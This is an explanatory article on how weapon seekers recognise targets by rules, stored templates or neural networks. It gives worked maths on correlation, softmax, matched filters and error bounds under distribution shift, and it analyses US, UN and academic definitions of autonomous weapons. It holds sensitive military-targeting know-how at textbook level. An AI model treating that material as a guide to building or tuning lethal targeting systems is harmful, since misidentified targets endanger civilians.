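# Deep-learning target recognition compared with rule-based and template-matching weapon seekers

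## How weapon seekers recognise a target

A seeker is the part of a guided weapon that finds a target and steers the weapon towards it. It consists of a sensor, such as a radar or an infrared camera, and a processor that interprets the sensor's output. Terminal guidance is the steering in the last part of the flight, when the weapon homes on the target itself. Automatic target recognition is any processing that labels sensor data as a type of target without a person doing so. Work on it goes back to the 1960s, according to Schachter's engineering textbook *Automatic Target Recognition* (2020).

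Weapon designers long relied on two methods. In the first, they wrote rules so that a seeker accepted an object as a target when measurements such as its size, its speed or the frequency of its radar fell within set limits. In the second, they stored signatures of known targets for the seeker to compare with its sensor data. Some weapons now use neural networks trained on large sets of labelled examples. Whether this creates a different kind of weapon or only improves its aim depends first on what each method does with the sensor data.

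### From search to impact

A weapon fired from long range usually covers most of the distance without its seeker. Inertial sensors, and often satellite positioning, guide it to an area where the crew expects a target. There the seeker switches on, and its processor has three tasks. Detection separates a possible target from clutter, which is everything else in the sensor's view. Classification assigns the object to a type, such as a tank or a truck. Tracking keeps the aim on the same object from frame to frame while both it and the weapon move. The guidance computer turns the tracked position into steering commands and repeats the calculation until impact.

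*A Low Cost Gun Launched Seeker Concept Design for Naval Fire Support* (Maurer, Rogala and colleagues, 2001) proposed a seeker for a projectile fired from a naval gun that would detect and select a target by itself, then issue the guidance commands. Clutter can disrupt detection. According to an article on missile seekers in the trade magazine Electronics For You, sunlight from the edge of a cloud can attract an infrared seeker as strongly as a jet aircraft does.

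Classification can be coarse or fine. In *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, a survey from the US Army Research Laboratory, Ratches (2011) uses the word only for coarse distinctions, such as tracked or wheeled. He calls telling a truck from a tank "recognition" and telling an American M1 tank from a Soviet T72 "identification". He found that performance fell significantly as the distinctions became finer. Machine-learning researchers use "classification" for all three, and that wider use is more common today.

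The word "detection" can also mislead, a problem Licata described to missile engineers in *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) Beyond the Year 2000*, part of a lecture series in the spring of 2000. Sensor designers speak of detection when the sensor registers enough energy from an object. Recognition designers start with "points of interest" and count one as a target only after sorting out false alarms and non-targets. Detection figures for a sensor and for a recognition system may therefore measure quite different things.

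Tracking requires no label. A visual tracker follows a chosen patch of the picture from frame to frame, equally well whether the patch shows a tank or a haystack. Engineers have long treated tracking and recognition as separate subjects. The *Workshop on Imaging Trackers and Autonomous Acquisition Applications for Missile Guidance*, held at the US Army Missile Command in November 1980, had separate sessions on recognition algorithms, imaging trackers and autonomous acquisition. Schachter attributes the separation mainly to poor sensor resolution, since a target that appears as a point can be followed but provides too little information for recognition. He expects the two disciplines to merge as pictures become sharper.

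How many of the three tasks the weapon performs depends on when it locks on, or begins to track one particular object. With lock-on before launch, the seeker already has the target in view while the missile is on its launcher. A pilot or gunner has picked out the target, and the weapon only has to track it. An operator can also choose the target during flight, over a data link. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that flies over an area until it dives on a target). Operators largely piloted these versions, but the terminal guidance could pursue the target they had selected even after the link failed.

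With lock-on after launch and no such link, the weapon itself must detect and classify the target. Ratches lists seekers of this type among his examples of fully autonomous target recognition. Their task depends heavily on what else is in view. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (US Department of Defense, 2023) calls the area in which a seeker can acquire a target the "acquisition basket". Its definitions include munitions whose users rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the basket contains only targets an operator has selected. Just Security reports that the White House ordered a review of the directive in 2026, so this wording may change. A crude detector may be enough if the basket holds one warship on an empty sea, but if it holds a street, the outcome of the attack depends on the classifier.

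### Measurements against limits

A rule-based seeker measures a few properties of an object and accepts it when every measurement falls within limits set by engineers. The available measurements depend on how many pixels the object covers. If it fills a single pixel, Licata says, the seeker can measure its brightness, how that brightness varies, its motion over several images and its place in a pattern such as a convoy on a road. Radar-guided anti-ship missiles had used this sort of recognition for years when he gave his lecture. If the object covers several pixels, the seeker can also measure its area and its ratio of height to width. Licata considers these measurements effective for sorting objects but insists that they cannot establish the type of target by themselves. Seekers can also measure radio signals, and the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to attack radar transmitters since the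 early 1990s.

Suppose engineers set limits of 6 to 8 metres for length and 3 to 4 metres for width, and require the object to be warmer than the ground. A tank with a warm engine passes. A delivery truck 7 metres long and 2.5 metres wide fails because it is too narrow. A large bulldozer passes because the rules don't require a gun or a turret.

Even very simple rules carry assumptions about the target. Schachter tested several hundred detection algorithms, many of which slide a small window over an infrared image and compare its contents with the surroundings. One of the plainest computes

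D = (average brightness inside the window) − (average brightness around it)

and ranked among the best on his images. A variant that ignores the sign of D did worse on the same images, yet Schachter thinks it the sturdier of the two, since D on its own fails on a vehicle that is colder than its background. The engineer who chooses D has decided that targets are hot, and anyone who reads the formula can find that decision in it.

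### Sliding a stored signature over the scene

Template matching uses a whole stored signature instead of a few measurements. The signature may be a picture, an edge outline or a radar profile. The processor lays this template over one part of the sensor image, scores how well the two match, then moves the template one pixel and repeats until it has covered the image. It accepts the best match if its score exceeds a threshold.

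The standard measure of agreement is normalised cross-correlation. Let t₁ to tₙ be the template's pixels and w₁ to wₙ the image pixels beneath them, with averages t̄ and w̄. The score is

r = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(wᵢ − w̄) / √[Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² × Σ(wᵢ − w̄)²]

Subtracting the averages removes differences in overall brightness, and the division removes differences in contrast. The result lies between −1 and +1, and +1 means the two patterns have the same shape.

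A template of four pixels, (1, 3, 1, 3), has an average of 2, so its deviations from the average are (−1, +1, −1, +1). The scene contains the same stripes at twice the brightness, (2, 6, 2, 6), with an average of 4 and deviations of (−2, +2, −2, +2). Multiplying the deviations pair by pair and adding the products gives 8. The squared deviations add up to 4 for the template and 16 for the scene, and dividing 8 by the square root of 4 × 16 gives r = +1. If the template moves one pixel along the scene, the pixels beneath it are (6, 2, 6, 2). Every scene deviation changes sign, the products add up to −8, and r = −1. Because a shift of one pixel can change the score from the highest possible to the lowest, the processor has to try every offset. Stripes are an extreme case, and on most real images the score declines more gradually as the template moves away from the match.

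Trying all offsets takes only computing time, because the stored numbers stay the same and merely move. An unseen viewing angle is harder to handle. The front of a tank shows different surfaces from its side, so shifting a picture of one cannot produce the other. The designer has to store more views or generate them from a model. Murphy, Rodriguez and Peterson (2013), in *Detection and Recognition of 3-D Targets*, therefore treat template matching for three-dimensional targets, in optical and radar images, as a search over a set of transformations. Storing one view for every 5 degrees around a vehicle takes 72 templates. Covering six different heights of view takes 432, and covering ten vehicle types takes 4,320, without allowing for distance or a turned turret. Schachter gives the Scud missile launcher as an example of a target with a movable part, since its outline changes when the crew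 raises the missile to fire.

Fixed targets are easier, since satellite positioning gives the weapon its direction of approach, and a large building consists mostly of edges that don't move. Licata used a building and an even simpler target, a plain square, to estimate how much detail a template needs. He first placed the square in a 256-by-256-pixel image of random noise and compared the template's score on the square with its highest score on the noise. The square had to measure at least 6 by 6 pixels to stand out, and at 8 by 8 the margin was still small. He then assembled a template of a building from lines at various angles. The first few lines raised the score rapidly, but further lines added more false matches than true ones because the clutter contained lines at every angle.

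The stored signature can show the ground along a missile's route instead of the target. *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching* (Irani and Christ, 1994) describes how the Tomahawk cruise missile corrects its position en route by matching camera frames to a stored map of the ground. The matcher reduces each frame to black and white, lays it over the map at every possible position and counts the pixels that agree, which is a simpler score than r. Unrelated images agree on about half of their pixels by chance, so the true position has to stand out as a peak above that level. Small errors of scale or rotation lower the peak. Sharper pictures help, but the amount of computation grows with the fourth power of the resolution, so doubling the resolution takes sixteen times the computation.

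### From pixels to percentages

A learned classifier starts from similar data but uses a neural network instead of limits chosen by an engineer or a stored picture of the target. The network is a long chain of simple calculations in which each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes the results to the next layer. In convolutional networks, a common type for images, the early layers slide small grids of weights across the picture, much as a template matcher slides its template. Unlike the template, the network's weights come from training, in which a computer runs labelled pictures through the network, compares each output with the label and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Engineers choose the network's layout, the list of target types and the training pictures.

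The last layer produces one score for each type on the list. Designers commonly turn these scores into percentages with the softmax formula. For scores z₁ to zₙ, the share of type i is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / [e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)]

where e is about 2.718. Suppose a picture receives a score of 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for bus. Then e⁴ is 54.6, e¹ is 2.7 and e⁰ is 1, which makes 58.3 in total. Division gives about 94% for tank, 5% for truck and 2% for bus (the rounded figures add up to 101). A usual measure of error in training is the negative logarithm of the share that the correct type received. If the picture does show a tank, the error is only 0.07. If it shows a truck, the error is 3.07, and the computer corrects the weights much more strongly.

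Only the differences between the scores affect the percentages, so scores of 14, 11 and 10 give the same result as 4, 1 and 0. The percentages must also add up to 100%, so the formula divides them among tank, truck and bus even when the object is a tractor. Designers can add a "none of these" category or require a minimum score, but the formula includes neither. In template matching, by contrast, an object that resembles no stored signature tends to score low against all of them.

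Schachter wrote in 2020 that nearly all target recognisers classified with feedforward networks, in which data pass in one direction from input to output. This does not establish that deep learning had replaced older methods, because his claim covers shallow networks as well as deep ones. In the systems he describes, an earlier step converts the candidate object into a list of features, so engineers may still have chosen what the network receives. Most of these systems assisted human operators, and he does not say how many missiles or drones carried a network.

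### Who supplies the knowledge

In a rule-based seeker, an engineer sets the limits that define what a target looks like. A template-matching seeker relies instead on a signature library that analysts compile and check. For the Tomahawk's maps, Irani and Christ recount, an analyst selected the scene from reconnaissance images, reviewed a computer forecast of how reliably the match would work, and adjusted the conditions of use. A learned classifier is trained on labelled pictures, so nobody has to write down which features distinguish a tank from a truck.

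After a mistake, an investigator with the recorded sensor data can replay a rule-based seeker's decision and identify the limit that let the wrong object through. For a template-matching seeker, she can compare the stored signature with the image by eye and read off the score and the offset. She can also read a neural network's weights, but there may be millions of them, and in general no single weight represents a gun barrel or a track. She can run the image again, alter parts of it, observe the scores and search the training set for similar images. These tests provide evidence about how the network behaves, but seldom a reason that she could compare with a design document. Rule-based and template-matching seekers are also hard for one person to survey when they have hundreds of interacting rules or thousands of templates.

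Designers often combine the methods in one weapon. A contrast test like Schachter's can nominate regions of the image, templates or a network can then label them, and a visual tracker can take over for the final approach. An earlier version of the Tomahawk's matcher added a rule to template matching, accepting a position only if its score exceeded a preset threshold and at least two of three successive frames fitted the missile's known motion. Introducing a network may therefore replace a single stage of the processing and leave engineers' limits on size, speed or search area in place.

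### Measures of performance

The same measures apply to all three methods. Probability of detection is the fraction of real targets that a system reports. False-alarm rate is the number of reports that match no real target, divided by the area searched. Ratches gives the usual units as false alarms per square degree of view for ground combat and per square kilometre for airborne sensors. To score a test, evaluators mark the true position of every target in the images and draw an error box around it. A report inside a box counts as a detection, and any other report counts as a false alarm. If a set of images covers 50 square kilometres and contains 100 targets, and the system detects 90 of them and produces 25 false alarms, the probability of detection is 0.9 and the false-alarm rate is 0.5 per square kilometre.

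A detection rate means little without the matching false-alarm rate, because lowering the threshold finds more targets but also admits more clutter. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots detections against false alarms for every threshold. To compare detectors fairly, Schachter set each threshold low enough to catch 90% of the targets and measured the percentage of clutter objects that got through. He used about 30,000 image regions for each of two infrared bands.

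Neither measure covers mistakes between types. For these, evaluators draw up a confusion matrix, a table with the true types in the rows and the reported types in the columns. The following numbers are invented, with 100 objects of each type:

| True type | Reported as tank | Reported as truck | Reported as bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Truck | 10 | 85 | 5 |
| Bus | 4 | 16 | 80 |

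The system is right in 255 cases out of 300, or 85%. For a weapon with orders to attack tanks, the most important number is the 4 in the bottom row, which counts buses reported as tanks. On a road with 5 tanks and 500 buses, the same rates would produce on average 4.5 correct tank reports and 20 false ones. The proportion of wrong attacks therefore depends on the mix of objects the weapon meets as well as on the classifier.

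The measures also depend on the test images. Ratches stresses that an ROC curve applies only to one combination of processor, scene, training set and test set, and that any change in the target's condition or background can alter the result. He reports an experiment in which evaluators ran a recogniser on real and computer-generated images. The probabilities of detection were similar, but the false-alarm rates differed greatly. The suggested cause was that the artificial backgrounds produced different false targets from real ones.

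## What would count as a change in the weapon's nature

A seeker that finds more tanks and mistakes fewer buses for tanks is a better seeker, but whether a learned classifier also makes it a different kind of weapon depends on how weapons are classified. If a weapon's job alone determines its category, a homing missile remains a homing missile whatever software identifies its targets. If risks and uses also matter, new software may be enough to move the missile into another category. Governments have had to take a position on this because they need to define autonomous weapons before they can restrict them.

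### The same job with better software

With an anti-tank missile that locks on after launch, the crew decides to attack, picks an area and fires, and the missile flies there, finds a tank and hits it. If engineers replace its template matcher with a neural network, the sensor, motor, warhead and crew's orders stay the same. The guidance computer still receives a label and a position and steers by them. The officer who ordered the attack is still responsible for it. If the network also makes fewer mistakes, it would be odd to put the new missile under stricter rules than the less accurate one it replaced.

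The history of target recognition has no obvious point at which a new kind of weapon began. Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, date template matching for target recognition to the 1980s. Engineers combined it with neural networks in the 1990s and turned increasingly to deep learning from the 2010s. The study also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the difficulty of separating AI from ordinary software. Russell notes that a thermostat follows two rules and asks whether it would become AI at 17 rules or 20.

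Some weapons, such as the radar-hunting Harpy drone, were finding their own targets well before deep learning. Kayser and Pletsch, who want strict legal limits on autonomous weapons, accept that AI is not essential for autonomy. Opacity isn't entirely new either, since hundreds of interacting rules are hard for one person to survey.

Rafael, an Israeli arms company, says its SPICE 250 glide bomb has moved from scene matching to learned recognition. Kayser and Pletsch caution that arms producers often use AI terms for marketing and that outsiders can hardly verify how sophisticated the software is. Even if the claim is accurate, how much the change matters depends on what the crew orders the bomb to attack.

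Suppose the crew chooses a particular bridge as its target. A scene-matching bomb compares its camera picture with a stored picture of that place. A bomb with a neural network flies to the same coordinates and may recognise the bridge from an angle the stored picture doesn't cover. The crew makes the same decision in both cases, and only the chance of a hit changes.

Suppose the crew wants to destroy any missile launcher within a certain valley. A network trained to recognise launchers can carry out this order, but scene matching can't, because a stored scene belongs to one place and launchers move. The crew now chooses a type of object and an area instead of a particular object, which is a real change in its decision. However, template matching with stored launcher signatures would permit the same order, so the change comes from recognising types instead of places, which doesn't require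 learning.

### New risks and new uses

Kayser and Pletsch start from the person who uses the weapon. The laws of war bind people, so whoever launches an attack must be able to judge beforehand whether its effects will be lawful and explain them afterwards. To do this, the user needs to understand what might trigger the weapon, know what else is in the area, and be able to limit where, for how long and against what the weapon operates. Kayser and Pletsch call the first of these "functional understanding" and compare it to a driver knowing what the car will do when she turns the wheel, without needing to understand the engine.

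They apply this standard to Goalkeeper and Phalanx, air-defence guns that fire automatically at incoming projectiles. These weapons caused far less concern than newer ones for three reasons: they stay in one place, their users are close by, and they respond to a simple "target profile", the set of conditions that triggers an attack. The first two reasons do not depend on how the weapon recognises targets. A long-range missile that uses stored templates also travels far from its user, so part of the case against newer weapons concerns distance and mobility.

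The third reason does bear on learned classifiers, though simplicity alone doesn't make a profile safe. The study's example of a simple profile is a landmine that explodes under a force of more than 10 kilograms. That rule is easy to understand, but it doesn't distinguish a soldier from a child. Kayser and Pletsch therefore worry less about a narrow profile, such as the signal of an air-defence radar, than about a broad one such as weight. They object to learned profiles because the user may not know whether they are narrow or broad. Even the developers may not know which characteristics lead a deep network to its answer, in which case nobody can list the unintended objects that would also trigger it.

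The comparison with driving also supports the other side. If a driver doesn't need to understand engines, perhaps a gunner doesn't need to understand network weights, provided that tests have established how the weapon behaves. The disagreement is then about whether tests reliably predict how the weapon will behave in places where nobody has tested it. Kayser and Pletsch also report the view of the researchers Rudin and Radin that a model can be both accurate and interpretable. If designers could use such models in seekers, the objection would apply to their choice of model and not to learning from examples as such.

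Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, doubt that test results carry over. They propose a separate legal category, AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems or "AI-LAWS", and define it by how a system behaves. A system belongs to the category if it meets two criteria:

1. It needs machine learning, such as a neural network, in order to function, and this brings AI-specific risks. The listed risks are misidentified targets, unpredictable escalation, drift after deployment, and poorer performance in environments unlike the training data.
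2. At least one capability that depends on machine learning contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, with some degree of autonomy. It makes no difference whether a person supervises.

The second criterion deliberately covers both weapons and software that advises commanders, because the team considers labels such as "fully autonomous" too easy to escape. For example, a loitering munition may switch between human approval and automatic attack from one mission to the next. By contrast, Simmons-Edler and colleagues treat the Harpy as a conventional weapon, since it uses simple tracking functions and behaves predictably.

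Their main technical argument is about brittleness, the often rapid decline in performance outside the training data, including after changes that a person would consider irrelevant. In one of their scenarios, a targeting model trained to recognize vehicles in forests misidentifies them in a desert. In another, developers train a weapon on images from many climates but validate it only in temperate Europe, and each round of tuning fits it more closely to the European tests. It may then do badly in the tropics even though the training data included them. Users may not notice the problem before combat, because it is hard to audit how the network reaches its decisions.

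These scenarios support the proposal only if learned seekers fail in this way more often, or less visibly, than older ones. Template matchers misidentify targets too, and a signature library also goes out of date when an enemy modifies its vehicles. The first criterion partly assumes the answer by including the risks in the definition, and those risks don't all apply equally to a seeker. If a classifier's weights stay fixed after training, the software doesn't change in the field, so "drift" can only mean that the surroundings have changed. The team's list of real systems, which includes the Russian Lancet and the Turkish Kargu loitering munitions, covers "unmanned or AI-centered capabilities", so being listed doesn't establish that a weapon uses a neural network to home on its target.

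Better accuracy can also lead commanders to use a weapon in places they would otherwise have avoided. On the invented road with 5 tanks and 500 buses, a classifier that mistook 4% of buses for tanks produced 20 false tank reports. Suppose a better one mistakes only 0.4%, producing 2 false reports, and still finds 90% of the tanks. A commander who would never have sent the first weapon to that road may send the second. If commanders send it to ten such roads, the false reports add up to 20 again, alongside 45 correct ones.

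### Who selects the target under US policy

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, uses a different test. It covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and DoD expressly includes guided munitions "capable of automated target selection". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces the two definitions. An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous one is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Examples of the semi-autonomous type include fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch homing munitions.

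A missile that locks on after launch finds its own target, but it can still count as semi-autonomous because the definition includes "specific target groups". If the operator has chosen a group and the acquisition basket should contain only its members, the choice counts as the operator's, even though the seeker determines which tank it hits. The definition also uses the word "intended", so a missile that strikes a bus by mistake is still a semi-autonomous weapon. The definitions don't mention templates or neural networks, so replacing one with the other leaves the missile in the same category as long as the crew selects targets as before.

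The permitted size of a group is less clear. Just Security quotes the directive's examples, among them "a particular formation of enemy tanks", and infers from the repeated word "particular" that a category such as "any armored vehicle" would probably be too broad. It then describes a harder case in which a brigade launches drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Better recognition makes the problem more pressing, because a seeker that can find a lone tank under trees makes the search worth attempting.

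An earlier version of the Department of Defense policy required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications failed, the weapon would not engage targets that nobody had selected beforehand. A drone that lost its link could continue towards the tank its operator had marked, but could not choose another target.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous affects the review it needs. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from a Washington research institute before the 2023 revision, the directive requires a senior review before development unless an exemption applies, but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that certain high-ranking officials can waive the review, for instance when there is an urgent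 military need. It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo the review. That could mean that the Pentagon had proposed no autonomous weapons, or that the other categories were wide enough to cover everything it had proposed. Either way, learned recognition had not by itself triggered a review.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that to keep up with AI. The deadline fell on 3 September 2026, and no revised directive has appeared in public. One may exist unpublished, since the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a report from Bloomberg News. The doctrine describes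 a future move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", though a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

Besides clearer limits on target groups, Just Security calls for the update to address AI elsewhere in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Autonomy may come to lie mainly in a network of connected platforms, which would make definitions based on a single weapon harder to apply. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues that the software that combines sensor feeds and chooses targets should itself count as a weapon system. If so, a definition that covers only the munition could miss the point at which software takes over the choice of target.

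### The United Nations texts

States have debated the same problem for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on particular types of arms. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted a characterisation of these systems by consensus. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), its working draft as of 18 December 2025, describes a combination of weapons and components that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" while it carries out these tasks. The adopted wording may differ.

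Neither this description nor the American one includes machine learning, but they treat the operator differently. Under the draft, a weapon can still qualify when a person has set the parameters of its targets. A missile sent against a particular tank formation could therefore be semi-autonomous under the American description and a lethal autonomous weapon under the Geneva draft. The experts allowed for certain types of system to be excluded later.

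The table below applies the three definitions to four weapons. The Harpy entries follow Just Security, which calls it "arguably" autonomous, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who call it conventional. The other entries are interpretations of the definitions' wording, not official rulings.

| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | UN draft of December 2025 | AI-LAWS criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, searching for radar transmitters | Arguably autonomous | Fits the description | No |
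| Missile with templates, fired at a particular tank formation | Semi-autonomous | Probably fits | No |
| The same missile with a learned classifier | Semi-autonomous | Probably fits | Yes |
| Drone with a visual tracker, aimed by an operator at one tank | Semi-autonomous | Probably doesn't fit | Only if the tracker needs machine learning |

The two missiles differ only in the last column. Learned recognition does matter elsewhere in the UN draft, in the rules on how states may develop and use these weapons. The draft says states should review any modification to an existing system that significantly affects how it identifies, selects or engages targets, or that alters its expected effects. A new classifier could easily be such a modification. States should also limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, prevent a system from significantly changing its own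 mission parameters, including through machine learning during the mission, and reduce bias in data sets. The draft prohibits the use of any such weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require.

The legal force of all this is still undecided. The Turkish news outlet Anews reported that in November 2026 the convention's review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which seeks a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, regretted that the conference did not give an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty.

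### Three questions for the evidence

These definitions rest on different features of a weapon, and each feature leads to a question about learned seekers that evidence could answer.

**Does the weapon's role change?** It does if the weapon makes a choice that a person used to make. The new weapon should be compared with an older one under the same orders. A drone with a classifier that attacks any radar vehicle in an area has taken over a choice from a pilot, but the Harpy already made that choice. Technical ability alone doesn't establish a change. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to recognise and track targets with an operator merely supervising. Yet Just Security reports that in 2023 the company's chief executive said the operator still had to approve each attack. Kayser and Pletsch point out that a maker can easily remove such an approval step. Evidence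 about the role must therefore include what crews actually decided, which brochures and laboratory scores don't show.

**Does the range of targets and places change?** Kayser and Pletsch observe that early autonomous weapons often had one category of target, such as incoming projectiles, whereas newer ones may have a catalogue. Unless the user restricts the catalogue before launch, a weapon sent after tanks may also attack other types on the list. The range of places matters just as much, as the example of the ten roads shows. Laboratory tests can show that a classifier copes with more types or backgrounds than a template matcher, but not that commanders will send the weapon to new places, so this question also needs records of use.

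**Does the way the weapon fails change, and how well can people predict it?** Average accuracy can hide where a weapon fails. Suppose weapon A misidentifies 10% of objects in every setting, while weapon B misidentifies 2% in nine settings out of ten and 40% in the tenth. If all ten settings are equally common, B's average error rate is (9 × 2 + 40) / 10, or 5.8%. That is lower than A's, but in the tenth setting B's error rate is four times A's. If users know which setting that is, they can avoid using B there and keep its error rate at 2%. Otherwise, they may use B there because its average is better.

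An older seeker can also fail in some conditions, such as when a heat seeker's target has cold engines, but an engineer can predict this from the seeker's rule before anyone fires the weapon. Predicting when a learned classifier will fail depends on what the network learned from its training images and how it responds when the images change.

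## What theory predicts for templates and for learned classifiers

Engineers can work out much of a template's behaviour on paper. For learned classifiers, theory mostly concerns error rates over large numbers of images.

### The best filter for a known signature

Suppose an engineer knows exactly how a target looks to the sensor, and the only disturbance is "white" noise, which varies independently from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of σ. Let s₁ to sₙ be the target's signature. The processor multiplies each pixel by a weight hᵢ and adds up the products. The signal-to-noise ratio of this sum is

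SNR = (Σhᵢsᵢ)² / (σ² × Σhᵢ²)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σhᵢsᵢ)² is at most Σhᵢ² × Σsᵢ², with equality only when the weights are proportional to the signature. The best weights are therefore the signature itself, which engineers call the matched filter. Its signal-to-noise ratio is Σsᵢ²/σ².

For the signature (−1, +1, −1, +1) and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the matched weights give a ratio of 4, while the weights (0, 1, 0, 1), which ignore the dark stripes, give 2. Adding up pixels helps more as the target gets larger. If a target covers 400 pixels and its signal in each is only a fifth as strong as the noise, the summed signal is still four times the standard deviation of the summed noise.

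If the noise also follows a normal distribution and the target's position is known, comparing the matched filter's output with a threshold gives the highest possible probability of detection for any chosen false-alarm rate. A neural network could at best equal that result, so learned classifiers can do better than templates only where these conditions fail, as they usually do in the field.

The viewing angle is rarely known, so the stored signature may not match the real one exactly. If the two correlate at r, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to r² of its best value, so a correlation of 0.7 loses about half. Storing more views helps, but each extra template can also produce false matches from noise. If one template matches by accident at 1 position in 100,000, a library of 4,320 templates may do so at up to about 4% of positions. Raising the threshold reduces these false matches but misses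 more targets. Crews also lower r when they add armour to their vehicles or cover them with branches.

Clutter breaks the assumption about noise. Walls and tree lines have structure, so neighbouring pixels vary together and can form edges like those of a vehicle. One version of the matched filter gives less weight to patterns common in the background, but the designer must know the background's statistics beforehand.

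### What a good test score guarantees

The basic guarantee for learned classifiers applies when training and test images come from the same distribution, meaning that the same process produces them with the same probabilities. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) explains that, under this condition, a classifier's measured error on enough examples is close to its true error. If a finished classifier makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 new images from that distribution, its long-run error rate probably lies between about 3.5% and 6.5%. The same calculation applies to templates and rules, because it doesn't depend on how the classifier works. If all 1,000 images came from a forest, the estimate gives no assurance about performance in a desert.

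Ben-David and colleagues derived a limit on the error after such a change, for classifiers that answer yes or no (tank or not a tank):

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the classifier, S is the source of the training images, and T is the place of use. The authors call T the "target domain", which has nothing to do with a weapon's target. The terms on the right are:

- **ε_S(h)**, the classifier's error rate on images like those in training.
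- **d(S, T)**, the divergence between the two places. Take any two classifiers of the same family and compare how often they disagree in S with how often they disagree in T. The divergence is twice the largest such difference that any pair produces.
- **λ**, the combined error in both places of the single classifier that does best on the two together. If λ is large, no classifier in the family suits both places.

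Suppose a classifier errs on 3% of forest images. The two classifiers whose rate of disagreement changes most between forest and desert disagree on 2% of forest images and 22% of desert images, so half the divergence is 20 percentage points. If λ is 4%, the classifier's error in the desert is at most 3% + 20% + 4% = 27%. It may be far lower, because the formula gives only an upper bound.

Armies can rarely estimate these terms for a battlefield. To measure λ, they would need labelled images from the place of attack, taken with the same kind of sensor and showing the enemy's current vehicles. An army with enough such images could measure the classifier's error there directly, without the formula.

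The divergence needs only unlabelled images, which is its main attraction, but an estimate from a sample requires a correction. With m images from each place, the correction is

4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

where δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. The quantity v, the VC dimension, measures the flexibility of the family of classifiers by the largest number of images that it can label in every possible way. With 10,000 images from each place, a v of only 100 and a δ of 5%, the correction is about 1.8. No error rate can exceed 1, so the limit is useless. Networks with millions of weights generally have a far larger v.

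Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, add that finding the worst pair of classifiers is not practical for neural networks. An incomplete search underestimates the divergence, which makes the calculated error limit too low. They calculated four newer limits for handwritten digits and chest X-rays, under conditions chosen to be favourable. All four exceeded 100% until the researchers used part of the training data to set a better starting point for the calculation, which made some of them informative.

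Even then, the calculation assumed that the correct label for a given image was the same in both places, and that every image that could occur in use could also occur in training. An enemy vehicle of a new type breaks the second assumption. Breitholtz and Johansson note that nobody can verify the first statistically without labels from the place of use.

Recent work has refined the formula, but it still needs these assumptions or labels. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) describes λ as loose and impossible to estimate, and measures changes in the images separately from changes in their correct labels. The distinction matters for weapons because desert sand behind a tank changes the image, whereas an army's capture of an enemy truck changes the correct label for an image that looks the same.

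A large divergence between the training data and the data met in use doesn't prove that a classifier will fail. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives an example in which a single pixel changes between training and use. That change can raise the divergence to its maximum, even though a classifier could easily ignore the pixel.

Another approach is to find a rival classifier that agrees with the trained one on the training images but disagrees with it as much as possible on unlabelled images from the new place. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) uses that disagreement to set an upper limit on the trained classifier's error in the new place, assuming that the true labels differ from the classifier's labels no more than the worst rival's do. According to *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy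 Surrogates* (2025), a poor search for the rival can put this limit below the true error.

A classifier can also report a short list of possible types instead of one. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that without labels from the new place, or extra assumptions, no method can guarantee lists that are both short and reliable for every type. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes a more cautious learner that may reject a batch of unfamiliar images instead of classifying them. A seeker that did this would need a rule for what to do next, such as breaking off the attack.

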